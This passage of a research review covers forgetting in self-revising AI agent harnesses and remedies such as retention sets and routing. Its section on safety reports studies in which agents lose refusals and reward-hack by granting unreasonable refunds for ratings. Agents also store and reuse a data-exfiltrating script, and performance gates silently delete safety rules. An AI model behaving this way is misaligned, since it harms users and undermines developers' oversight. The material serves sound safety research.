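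Meta-Harness made the same reversal on the compound stream. It had added a rule against guessing missing details to its prompt, memory and skill files, but a single accepted edit later overwrote all three. The share of runs in which the agent asked for missing details fell from 60.8% to 8.5%. Storing a rule in several places offers little protection if the optimiser can change them all at once.

Both rules were correct for the tasks that produced them. A better rule would have been to ask if a required detail is missing and to act otherwise. But neither block contained both situations, so an optimiser given only the latest failures had little evidence that the rule needed this condition.

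### Memories for the wrong task

ReasoningBank avoids overwriting because it only adds memories. This works well when the groups are far apart. On the domain stream, once a group had memories of its own, the agent never received a memory from another domain and forgot nothing.

Before that point, every memory the agent received came from another group, because ReasoningBank always supplies its closest match. On the compound stream, it gave the agent notes on SQL when user requests were incomplete, and accuracy fell as much as 3.2 points below the seed's.

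A minimum similarity of 0.7, on ReasoningBank's scale where 1 means identical, would prevent most such mismatches. A question's closest match averaged 0.77 or more within its group and 0.64 or less in other groups, except between the two kinds of BFCL request. The cut-off would also stop the agent from reusing general SQL advice on a new database, because two databases score hardly higher than a database and a science experiment.

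No similarity cut-off can separate the two kinds of BFCL request, because users phrase them in nearly the same words. The average similarity of the closest match is about 0.84 both within and between the groups. After both blocks, the agent retrieved a memory from a complete request for 52% of incomplete requests, and that memory contained advice to act at once. Chen and colleagues call this a retrieval collision. On the workflow stream, the gain on incomplete requests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5.

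### Mixed streams and the limits of the study

Mixing the groups from the start did not solve the problem, even though the optimiser then kept seeing failures of every kind. When Chen and colleagues mixed the four groups of the compound stream, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, and both databases ended below the seed. ReasoningBank's gain fell from 2.8 to 2.3, while Meta-Harness's rose from 0.8 to 1.9. The groups still had to use the same prompt, and GEPA cut the share of forum rules from 37% to 6% even though forum questions kept arriving.

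The study covers one model, four streams and short blocks. Each group appears in only one or two orders, and the effects may depend on the order. For example, an agent that learned to act before it learned to ask might end up asking too often. Longer blocks might give the optimiser time to write better rules, or more time to overwrite old ones. Eight attempts per test task measure a finished harness well, but they don't show how much the result would change if the optimiser revised the harness again from the start. The mechanisms are better supported than the exact averages, because Chen and colleagues could find them in the prompts and memories. Capability-Preserving Evolution, from *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), and Harness Continual Learning are two attempts to limit forgetting.

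### Retention measured by cost

An agent may still be able to do an old task but need far more work to do it. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Eval*, measure this with tokens. The agent does a task, then three unrelated ones, then either the first task again or a variant with different details, such as another file name. The measure is the relative change in cost between the first and last task:

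$$\frac{T_{\text{last}} - T_{\text{first}}}{T_{\text{first}}}$$

A negative value means the agent kept something useful from its first attempt. The agent framework GenericAgent had a median change of −35.2% on the same task and −29.2% on the variant. OpenClaw's median change was −13.1% on the same task but +22.2% on the variant. Jiang, Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to memorised answers that OpenClaw could reuse only if the task was identical.

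GenericAgent probably lost part of its saving after the interruption. Its mean cost fell by 60% when it repeated a task immediately, compared with a median saving of 35% after the interruption. The comparison is rough because it sets a mean against a median.

*SEA-Eval* also gives each agent a "stability" score, which it describes as performance after interference. But the published values are the changes between consecutive repetitions of a task, or between consecutive variants, with no unrelated task in between. They measure how consistent an agent's costs are, not how much it retains.

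### Refusals that fade with practice

Agents also have abilities that no practice task rewards, such as refusing to write malicious software. Chen and colleagues' definitions can cover these if the developer treats harmful requests as a group that never gets a training block. Any drop below the seed's score on that group then counts as interference. A benchmark made up only of useful tasks won't show this drop, and its score may even rise.

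*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested two agents on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code, before and after the agents revised themselves on ordinary programming tasks. SE-Agent, using Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and stored strategies from its attempts in memory. AFlow, using Qwen2.5-72B, worked on short coding problems for twenty rounds to improve its workflow.

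| What changed | Refused, before | Refused, after | Produced harmful code, before | Produced harmful code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (SE-Agent) | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The weights stayed fixed in both cases. AFlow's final workflow, which looks harmless, writes three answers and combines them. The combining step favors detailed answers, so it selected a working malicious program over a simulation that only printed text.

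Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original level. A similar instruction in AFlow's combining step raised AFlow's rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

Other experiments in the same paper are weaker evidence of decline. Eight models made or used unsafe tools in an average of 65.5% of 25 test cases, but there was no comparison with agents that had no saved tools. The results show that tools an agent writes for itself can be dangerous, but not that the agent became less careful.

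Safety can also collapse suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved well until the test at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Tests only at the start and end of the run would have detected the change but not the event behind it.

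In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories drawn only from harmless tasks and measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests. The rate rose for every model on all three benchmarks. With GPT-4o on BrowserART, which covers harmful tasks in a web browser, it rose from 37% to 51% when the agent collected memories as it worked. With extra instructions of the same length instead of memories, the rate was 38%, so a longer prompt alone explains little of that increase.

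Zhao and colleagues think safety declined because memories of successful work describe how to act and never when to refuse. Retrieving more of these memories made the agents less safe, even though each was harmless by itself. But part of the apparent decline reflects greater competence. In 18% to 39% of the cases they inspected on a household benchmark, the memory mainly corrected the format of the agent's commands, and the agent had seemed safe before because it could not complete the task.

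Adding memories of refusals stopped most of the decline on harmful requests, but it made the agent worse at harmless tasks. A developer therefore has to measure both, since an agent that refuses everything would look perfectly safe if tested only on harmful requests.

### Harm during ordinary work

An agent can also become unsafe on harmless requests. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-revising personal assistants with unrevised copies. Revision raised the share of test tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2%, but the revised assistants broke a safety rule in 43.9% of these tests, and the unrevised ones in none. One revised assistant, for example, wrote itself a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked it to.

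The zero is misleading because Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which the unrevised assistant was safe and the revised one was not. A fairer comparison includes every version of each task they tried. On those, the revised assistants failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unrevised ones in 833 (24%). Even this may overstate the typical difference, since they kept rewriting tasks to make the revised assistant fail.

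Harmful requests during learning make the problem worse. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents alternated between malicious and harmless tasks, then did three harmless tasks in a new session with only their skill files carried over. All 21 combinations of agent and revision method saved unsafe skills, and 15 repeated the harm in the new session. In one example, a user has the agent save a code-repository script that sends private settings to an outside address, and the agent brings it back when later asked for the "standard" scripts.

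Success on harmless tasks during learning rose in 15 of the 21 combinations, so scoring useful work would have favoured many of the methods that also stored harmful skills. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless practice is enough to weaken refusals, because they tested the agents on harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues' new session contained only ordinary work.

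### Safeguards that disappear unnoticed

Even a safety test at every checkpoint can miss the loss of a rule if other rules guard against the same harm. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) gave an agent four overlapping rules against using another person's login. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two of the rules were each enough on their own, so deleting just one of them had almost no measurable effect.

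They then proposed deleting one rule at a time and used different performance gates to accept or reject each deletion. A gate that accepted any higher score let through 48% of the deletions, mostly by chance, and five of its six runs ended with an unsafe harness. A gate with a significance test let through 4%, and none of its runs ended with an unsafe harness.

The significance test failed when a safeguard really did lower task success. In a simulated operations service, one rule made the agent ask an owner before deleting files, and So and colleagues set the rule to lower task success by 15 points. All six runs stayed safe with batches of 20 tasks, but all six became unsafe with batches of 40. Larger batches make a gate better at detecting real gains, and removing the rule is a real gain if the gate counts only completed tasks.

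The missing rules mattered when a weaker model ran the harness. One harness had lost three rules under a gate that also checked for harm. With DeepSeek, the agent misused logins in 2.5% of runs. With the weaker Qwen3-30B, which depended on a missing rule that DeepSeek didn't need, it did so in 57.5%. Two stronger models misused logins in at most 5% of runs. Qwen3-30B solves only about 5% of the ordinary tasks, so few developers would choose it.

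Most of these deletions were planted, so they show what a gate would accept, not how often an optimiser would propose such deletions. When So and colleagues ran GEPA three times without planting anything, it kept every safety rule word for word. But in two of the runs, it rewrote a note elsewhere in the prompt to tell the agent to log in with whatever details were stored there. With those two harnesses, DeepSeek still obeyed the safety rules and did no harm, but Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 with the seed harness.

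## Keeping earlier abilities while the agent learns

A developer can limit forgetting by rejecting edits that break old tasks, by steering the optimiser away from changing what already works, or by storing lessons for different tasks separately. Rejecting or discouraging edits also blocks some useful ones. Separate storage leaves the agent free to learn, but it works only if the agent can tell which lessons a task needs.

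### Rerunning old tasks before accepting an edit

The most direct safeguard is a retention set, a collection of earlier tasks that the agent reruns with each candidate harness. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, build their acceptance rule around one. Let $c$ be the current harness, $c'$ the candidate, $V$ a set of validation tasks of the kind the agent is now learning, and $A$ the retention set. $P(c, V)$ is the score on $V$, and $q(c, a)$ is 1 if the agent solves old task $a$ and 0 if it fails. The system calculates a gain and a loss:

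$$\Delta = P(c', V) - P(c, V)$$

$$D = \sum_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\left[q(c,a) = 1 \text{ and } q(c',a) = 0\right]$$

It accepts the candidate only if:

$$\Delta \ge \delta, \quad D \le b, \quad v(c') = 1$$

The loss $D$ is the number of old tasks that the agent solves with the current harness but fails with the candidate, and $b$ is the largest loss allowed. The last condition requires valid output and legal use of tools.

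Suppose the SQL agent is learning the hospital database, and a candidate edit fixes three old racing questions but breaks two others. The total number of correct racing answers rises by one, but $D = 2$, so the system rejects the edit if $b$ is 0 or 1. HarnessEvolve would accept the same result on an old batch because it compares totals. It also checks only the two most recent earlier batches.

The optimiser never sees the retention tasks, so it can't write their answers into a skill file. It does receive overall statistics on them, which could reveal a little over many rounds. A model chooses the retention tasks from those the agent has met, favouring failures, formatting errors and borderline cases, along with some typical examples. But a task the agent currently fails can't add to $D$, so a retention set full of failures protects fewer existing abilities than its size suggests.

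The limit also applies to each edit separately. With $b = 1$, ten accepted edits could break ten old tasks, because each edit is compared with the harness that the previous edit produced.

### What a strict limit costs

Kang and colleagues compared a limit of zero with no limit. The text stream starts with multi-step questions, moves through logic and arithmetic, and ends with more multi-step questions. The image stream covers detecting objects, writing captions, locating described objects and answering questions. Forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from the best score on each earlier task.

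| Stream | Final score, no loss allowed | Forgetting | Final score, no limit | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld household tasks | 61.74 | 2.64 | 62.98 | 10.94 |
| Text, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 70.65 | 0.27 | 76.10 | 0.40 |
| Text, Qwen3.6-27B | 62.00 | 1.27 | 66.15 | 7.87 |
| Images, Qwen3.6-27B | 68.92 | 0.22 | 67.96 | 0.81 |

The effect of the strict limit varied a lot across models and tasks. With DeepSeek on text tasks, it lowered the score by more than five points and prevented almost no forgetting, so it mostly blocked useful edits. With Qwen on the same tasks, it prevented a good deal of forgetting, but the final score was no better than the model's score without a harness. On image tasks, the strict version led to less forgetting and a higher final score.

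On ALFWorld, the paper's text gives 55.56% as the best rival score, but its table shows 60.68% for MemRL, which learns which stored experiences to reuse. The version without a limit therefore leads by 2.3 points, not 7.4. Even that lead depends on how the six task categories are averaged, since they range from 17 to 31 episodes. Of the 134 episodes, the two versions each solved 81 and MemRL solved 80. MemRL's forgetting was only 1.76 points.

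The ALFWorld experiment also doesn't test the rule as written. A model judged each edit from records of past tasks, because replaying those tasks could alter the state of the simulated household. The two versions differ in how much loss they tolerate, but here a model estimates that loss.

A separate experiment on the text stream did rerun old tasks, with 80 retained from each earlier task type:

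| Old tasks an edit may break | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.25% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 63.46% | 1.22 |
| 3 | 62.04% | 2.00 |
| No limit | 60.13% | 3.45 |

Forgetting rose steadily as the limit on losses loosened, which is good evidence that the rule works as intended. The evidence for allowing exactly one loss is weaker. Most of its advantage over allowing none came from arithmetic, where accuracy was 92.3% instead of 84.3%, and another run might favour a different limit. Even with no losses allowed, the agent forgot a little on the test questions, because the retention set covers only some of what it can do.

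Each new task type increases the amount of checking. By the fourth type in this experiment, each candidate had to run on 240 old tasks as well as 80 current ones.

### When old tasks fail by chance

An old task can fail even when the edit didn't break it, so a limit of zero can reject harmless edits. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reran an agent with unchanged memory on tasks it had previously solved at every attempt, and the agent failed at least one attempt on 25.9% of them. At that rate, if a rule required a perfect record on ten such tasks, an edit that did nothing would pass only about 5% of the time ($0.741^{10}$).

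Accepted updates broke 4 of 42 such tasks, or 9.5%. The rate was lower than with no change, probably because the gate had selected updates that scored well on the same tasks. Kang and colleagues reduce variation between runs on their main text stream by turning off the model's random sampling. If an agent needs randomness or works in an unpredictable environment, a developer should repeat the old tasks and allow for the failures that occur even with an unchanged harness.

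Rerunning only part of the retention set saves attempts. *ESCROW* (2026) draws a fresh sample of earlier cases in each round and requires the candidate to score at least $1 - \epsilon$ times the baseline in every category, so a gain in one category can't offset a loss in another. The guarantee is only probabilistic for cases outside the sample. For example, if an edit breaks 8 of 400 old questions and the system reruns 40, it has a 43% chance of missing all eight. Later samples may include them, but by then the current harness fails them too, so comparing a new candidate with it won't reveal the loss. The system therefore also has to keep results from older versions.

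### Gates that test only current tasks

Chen and colleagues tested a version of Meta-Harness that has no retention set and accepts an edit only if it raises the score on validation tasks from the current block. They also tested the system without this rule, so that it adopted the best candidate at every checkpoint, on the topic and workflow streams, where the rule had blocked at least half of the edits. Without the rule, stability fell from −0.3 to −3.1 on the topic stream and from −0.5 to −5.5 on the workflow stream.

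The gate protected old abilities by leaving the harness unchanged, without testing those abilities, so the agent learned little. Meta-Harness had a plasticity of −2.0 on the topic stream and 3.8 on the workflow stream, compared with 1.7 and 11.0 for GEPA. This comparison is only a rough measure of how much learning the gate prevented, because the two methods edit different parts of the harness. Chen and colleagues report the stability of the ungated runs but not their plasticity.

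Such a gate does not protect against an edit that helps current tasks and harms old ones. On the compound stream, Meta-Harness accepted the edit that overwrote its advice to ask for missing details, because every request in the current block was complete. A small retention set of incomplete requests would probably have caught it. SkillOpt also tests edits only on a current selection set and shows a similar weakness. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, it forgot less often than the baseline but had the largest average loss of the methods compared.

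Removing a gate does not always cause harm. In one run of *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, the system recorded the gate's decisions without enforcing them. The gate would have rejected two of three updates for apparent losses of 10.4 and 6.2 points. But on separate tasks, all three versions scored between 14.5 and 18.0 points above the starting memory. The gate used only 10 to 14 tasks, too few to detect losses of that size reliably. The system also only adds to its memory, so a bad update is less likely to destroy an old lesson than a bad rewrite of Meta-Harness's files.

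### Penalising change

*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* proposes Capability-Preserving Evolution (CPE), which makes preservation part of the search for an edit:

$$c_t = \arg\min_c \; L_t(c) + \lambda\, \Omega(c, c_{t-1})$$

$L_t$ is the loss on the current tasks. $\Omega$ measures how far the new harness departs from whatever made the previous one successful, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. When $\lambda = 0$, the objective depends only on the current tasks.

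The paper justifies the penalty with an argument from calculus. Suppose a model's weights are at a point where the loss on old tasks is as low as it can be nearby. A small training step of size $\eta$, in the direction $g$ set by the new tasks, raises the old loss by about:

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g$$

$H$ is the curvature of the old loss, which describes how steeply that loss climbs in each direction. Halving the step cuts the damage to a quarter, and a step in a direction with no curvature does almost no damage. A good penalty therefore limits changes to the weights that old tasks depend on and lets the others change. CPE does this by estimating how important each weight was to earlier tasks.

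For prompts and skill files, the argument is best read as an analogy, because text edits have no equivalent of a small step. Deleting "not" from a rule changes three letters and can reverse the agent's behaviour, while forty new lines about hospital records may have no effect on racing questions. The formula also requires a loss that varies smoothly, but there is nothing halfway between "ask for missing details" and "never ask".

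In fact, CPE calculates no numerical penalty when it revises a workflow. It describes the original workflow's main goals, output rules and ways of avoiding failure in the optimiser's instructions, to discourage the optimiser from rewriting them. The paper tests this on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Both versions start from a workflow built on simple tasks and then revise it on complex ones. With GPT-5.1, the final workflows scored as follows:

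| Tasks | Unconstrained revision | CPE |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Complex | 23.9% | 33.4% |

These are averages over the three companies. On the simple tasks, they correspond to 27 and 35 successes out of 68. On the complex tasks, CPE had 18 more successes in 145 attempts, but 16 of the 18 came from the shop. The comparison also covers only the two finished workflows, so it doesn't show how far either fell below the original.

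CPE improved both kinds of task, which suggests that it did more than trade new skills for old ones. The unconstrained optimiser kept adding validation steps, some of which rejected good actions, while CPE's workflow stayed shorter. An instruction to keep the workflow short might have achieved part of the gain. Testing a third version with only that instruction would separate the benefit of a shorter workflow from the benefit of preserving old behaviour.

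CPE takes different forms for memory stores and model weights. In a memory store, it protects entries that have repeatedly proved useful, which cut the average loss on old tasks from 2.3 to 0.7 points. For model weights, where the curvature argument fits best, the penalty raised final accuracy on medical questions by only 0.1 to 1.4 points. These experiments therefore support using CPE in practice more than its theory does.

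### Adding entries instead of rewriting

An optimiser that never rewrites old advice can't lose that advice by compressing it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) introduced ACE, one of the methods HarnessEvolve was compared with, partly to prevent "context collapse". In context collapse, a model rewrites a long prompt as a whole and produces a much shorter one that has lost most of the useful detail. A milder case occurred when GEPA condensed seven sections of SQL advice into one.

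ACE stores advice as separate entries, each with its own identifier. The optimiser adds entries or updates individual ones, for example by changing a count of how often an entry has helped. A later step compares entries by meaning and removes duplicates, either after every update or only when the text no longer fits the model's context window. *Agentic Context Engineering* reports that ACE scored 8.6% higher on average than strong competing methods on financial tasks and adapted 86.9% faster, but neither figure measures forgetting.

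The danger is that the text keeps growing. In *RIZZ*, Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) ran ACE with Claude Haiku 4.5 on TRACE, a sequence of varied language tasks. ACE's advice eventually exceeded the model's 200,000-token context window, and ACE scored 4.7%, while the same model with no memory scored 63.7%. Stricter removal of old entries might have prevented this, but would also bring back the risk of deleting something useful.

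Adding entries doesn't resolve contradictions either. An agent that reads both "ask before acting" and "act at once" still needs to know when each applies.

### Separate files and routing

A developer can give the SQL agent a separate skill file for each database and let the optimiser edit only the file for the database in use. Edits for the hospital database then don't change the file for the racing database. The agent also needs a router, which identifies the kind of task and loads the matching file.

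Software work shows why this may be necessary. Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, revised harnesses on one kind of programming task and then on another. With Meta-Harness, the bug-fixing score fell from 94.0% to 32.0% after five rounds of revision on adding features. Five rounds on writing tests cut the bug-fixing score by 98% of its value. With Agentic Harness Engineering, the change to writing tests reduced it to zero. The scores come from only 50 bug-fixing tasks, which the optimiser had already used for revision, but the falls are too large to be noise.

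Zhao and colleagues traced 87.1% of the newly failed tasks to conflicts over verification. For example, a harness revised for writing tests blocks a submission if the new test already passes on the faulty code, because the test is supposed to expose the fault. The same check can block a bug fix, which changes the source code itself, so the agent may still be able to fix the bug but not to submit the fix.

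A retention set would rule out such a check, so the agent wouldn't have it when writing tests. Keeping a separate check for each kind of task would let the agent use both. Zhao and colleagues diagnose the conflict but don't test this remedy.

RIZZ automates the separation for memories. A model labels each incoming task by what it requires and by subject, such as completing a code snippet that uses NumPy arrays. The system sends the task to an existing branch of memory with a closely matching label, or opens a new branch. Each branch stores successful examples, rules with a record of whether each one helped or harmed, and common mistakes. The agent can borrow examples and rules from other branches, but not records of mistakes. The system limits the prompt to 64,000 tokens and drops the least important material first.

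| Benchmark | Score without memory | Score with RIZZ | Hours without memory | Hours with RIZZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamBench (tasks with feedback) | 60.1% | 63.4% | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| TRACE | 63.7% | 70.6% | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| LongMemEval-S (long conversations) | 20.2% | 48.4% | 0.4 | 18.2 |
| τ-Bench (customer service) | 35.2% | 40.0% | 3.0 | 3.5 |

RIZZ improved every score, but most runs took much longer. On TRACE, Goel and colleagues saw no mixing of branches between tasks, even though the system received no task labels. The average scores don't show how much the agent lost on each task after moving to the next, so they are indirect evidence about forgetting.

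Routing is hardest when two tasks look alike but need opposite behaviour. ReasoningBank's similarity search couldn't separate complete requests from incomplete ones. A model that labels tasks by what they require might detect that a detail is missing, but none of RIZZ's four benchmarks was designed to test this. For two such tasks, one rule with an explicit condition may be safer than two files.

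### Snapshots and rollback

Saving every accepted harness takes few resources and makes any loss reversible if somebody notices it. Fu and colleagues want each edit to come with a kind of contract that states which part changes, which failure the edit should fix, what must stay the same, which test could prove the edit wrong, and how to undo it. The change manifest in Agentic Harness Engineering already covers much of this, but its poor forecasts of regressions show that the contract also needs to be checked with an actual retention test.

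Undoing a single edit keeps later lessons, but can fail if later edits depend on the one removed. Restoring a whole snapshot avoids that problem but discards everything learned since the snapshot was taken. Neither method reverses what the agent has done in the outside world, such as sending an email.

The system could also keep the snapshot from the end of each block and have a router select it whenever that kind of task returns, rather than replace the current harness. In Chen and colleagues' results, plasticity is the gain of each group's own snapshot, so it is also the final gain that a perfect router would have achieved. Such a router would have raised the average final gain from 3.7 to 6.2 points for GEPA, from 2.5 to 3.3 for ReasoningBank, and from 1.4 to 2.2 for Meta-Harness.

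Real gains would be smaller, because the system would have to detect when the kind of task changes and would sometimes choose the wrong snapshot. Old snapshots also lack later improvements. On the domain stream, where practice on later tasks helped with earlier ones, the same scheme would have lowered GEPA's gain from 6.2 points to 4.7.

### Training a small adapter as well

*Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (Bi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines a changing harness with some training of the model. Its system, HaMo, turns expert trajectories into short experience cards that give the task, the starting conditions and an outline of the solution. HaMo also trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original weights stay fixed. The training data mixes selected new trajectories with replayed old ones, and includes the cards so that the model learns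 to follow them.

The agent, built on Qwen3-8B, learned science experiments in ScienceWorld, then household tasks in ALFWorld, then online shopping in WebShop. The table shows scores out of 100.

| Version | ScienceWorld, just after learning it | ScienceWorld, final | ALFWorld, final | WebShop, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 37.6 | 44.5 | 45.7 |
| Cards only | – | 39.4 | 47.1 | 43.4 |
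| Adapter only, no replay | 54.0 | 24.6 | 69.3 | 58.7 |
| HaMo | 52.4 | 52.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 |

Cards alone changed little, which fits the earlier finding that weak models often fail to use the advice in their harness. The adapter alone learned quickly, then lost more than half of its ScienceWorld score. HaMo kept that score but did slightly worse than the adapter alone on ALFWorld. Because the adapter-only version lacked both cards and replay, the experiment doesn't show which of them prevented the forgetting.

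HaMo's retention also depends on the order of tasks. When the agent learned shopping first, then science and then household tasks, its science score fell from 55.2 to 47.4 during the household stage. Training is slower and more expensive than editing a file. Restoring old behaviour requires a snapshot of the adapter as well as the harness. Bi and colleagues also rely on expert trajectories, which an agent learning only from its own attempts may not have.

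### Matching the remedy to the change

The best remedy depends on how the new tasks differ from the old ones. Some of the pairings of task difference and remedy below are based on a diagnosis of what went wrong, without a direct test of the remedy.

| Change in the tasks | Remedy to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New subject, same kind of work, such as another database | A separate skill file for each subject, with a retention set for shared instructions | Indirect: Chen and colleagues saw racing accuracy fall as other rules displaced racing advice in a shared prompt |
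| Similar requests that need opposite behaviour | One rule with an explicit condition, tested on both kinds of request | Diagnosis only: similarity search mixed up the two kinds of request in the study by Chen and colleagues |
| Same setting, different product, such as tests instead of bug fixes | Separate instructions and submission checks, chosen by a router | Diagnosis only: Zhao and colleagues traced 87.1% of new failures to verification conflicts |
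| A wholly different environment | Separate memories, retrieved by similarity or through a router | Direct for similarity: ReasoningBank forgot nothing on the domain stream. Indirect for routing: Goel and colleagues report higher average scores |
| Harder tasks of the same kind | Tell the optimiser what to preserve, and keep simple tasks in the retention set | Direct for the instruction, but small: CPE beat unconstrained revision on simple and complex tasks in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* |
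| A series of task types that the agent can safely rerun | A retention set with a small loss limit | Direct: forgetting rose from 0.39 to 3.45 points as Kang and colleagues loosened the limit |
| Different environments, with a small model that developers can train | Experience cards and an adapter, with replay of old tasks | Direct for the whole system: HaMo kept its ScienceWorld score in the main experiment by Bi and colleagues, but not in every task order |
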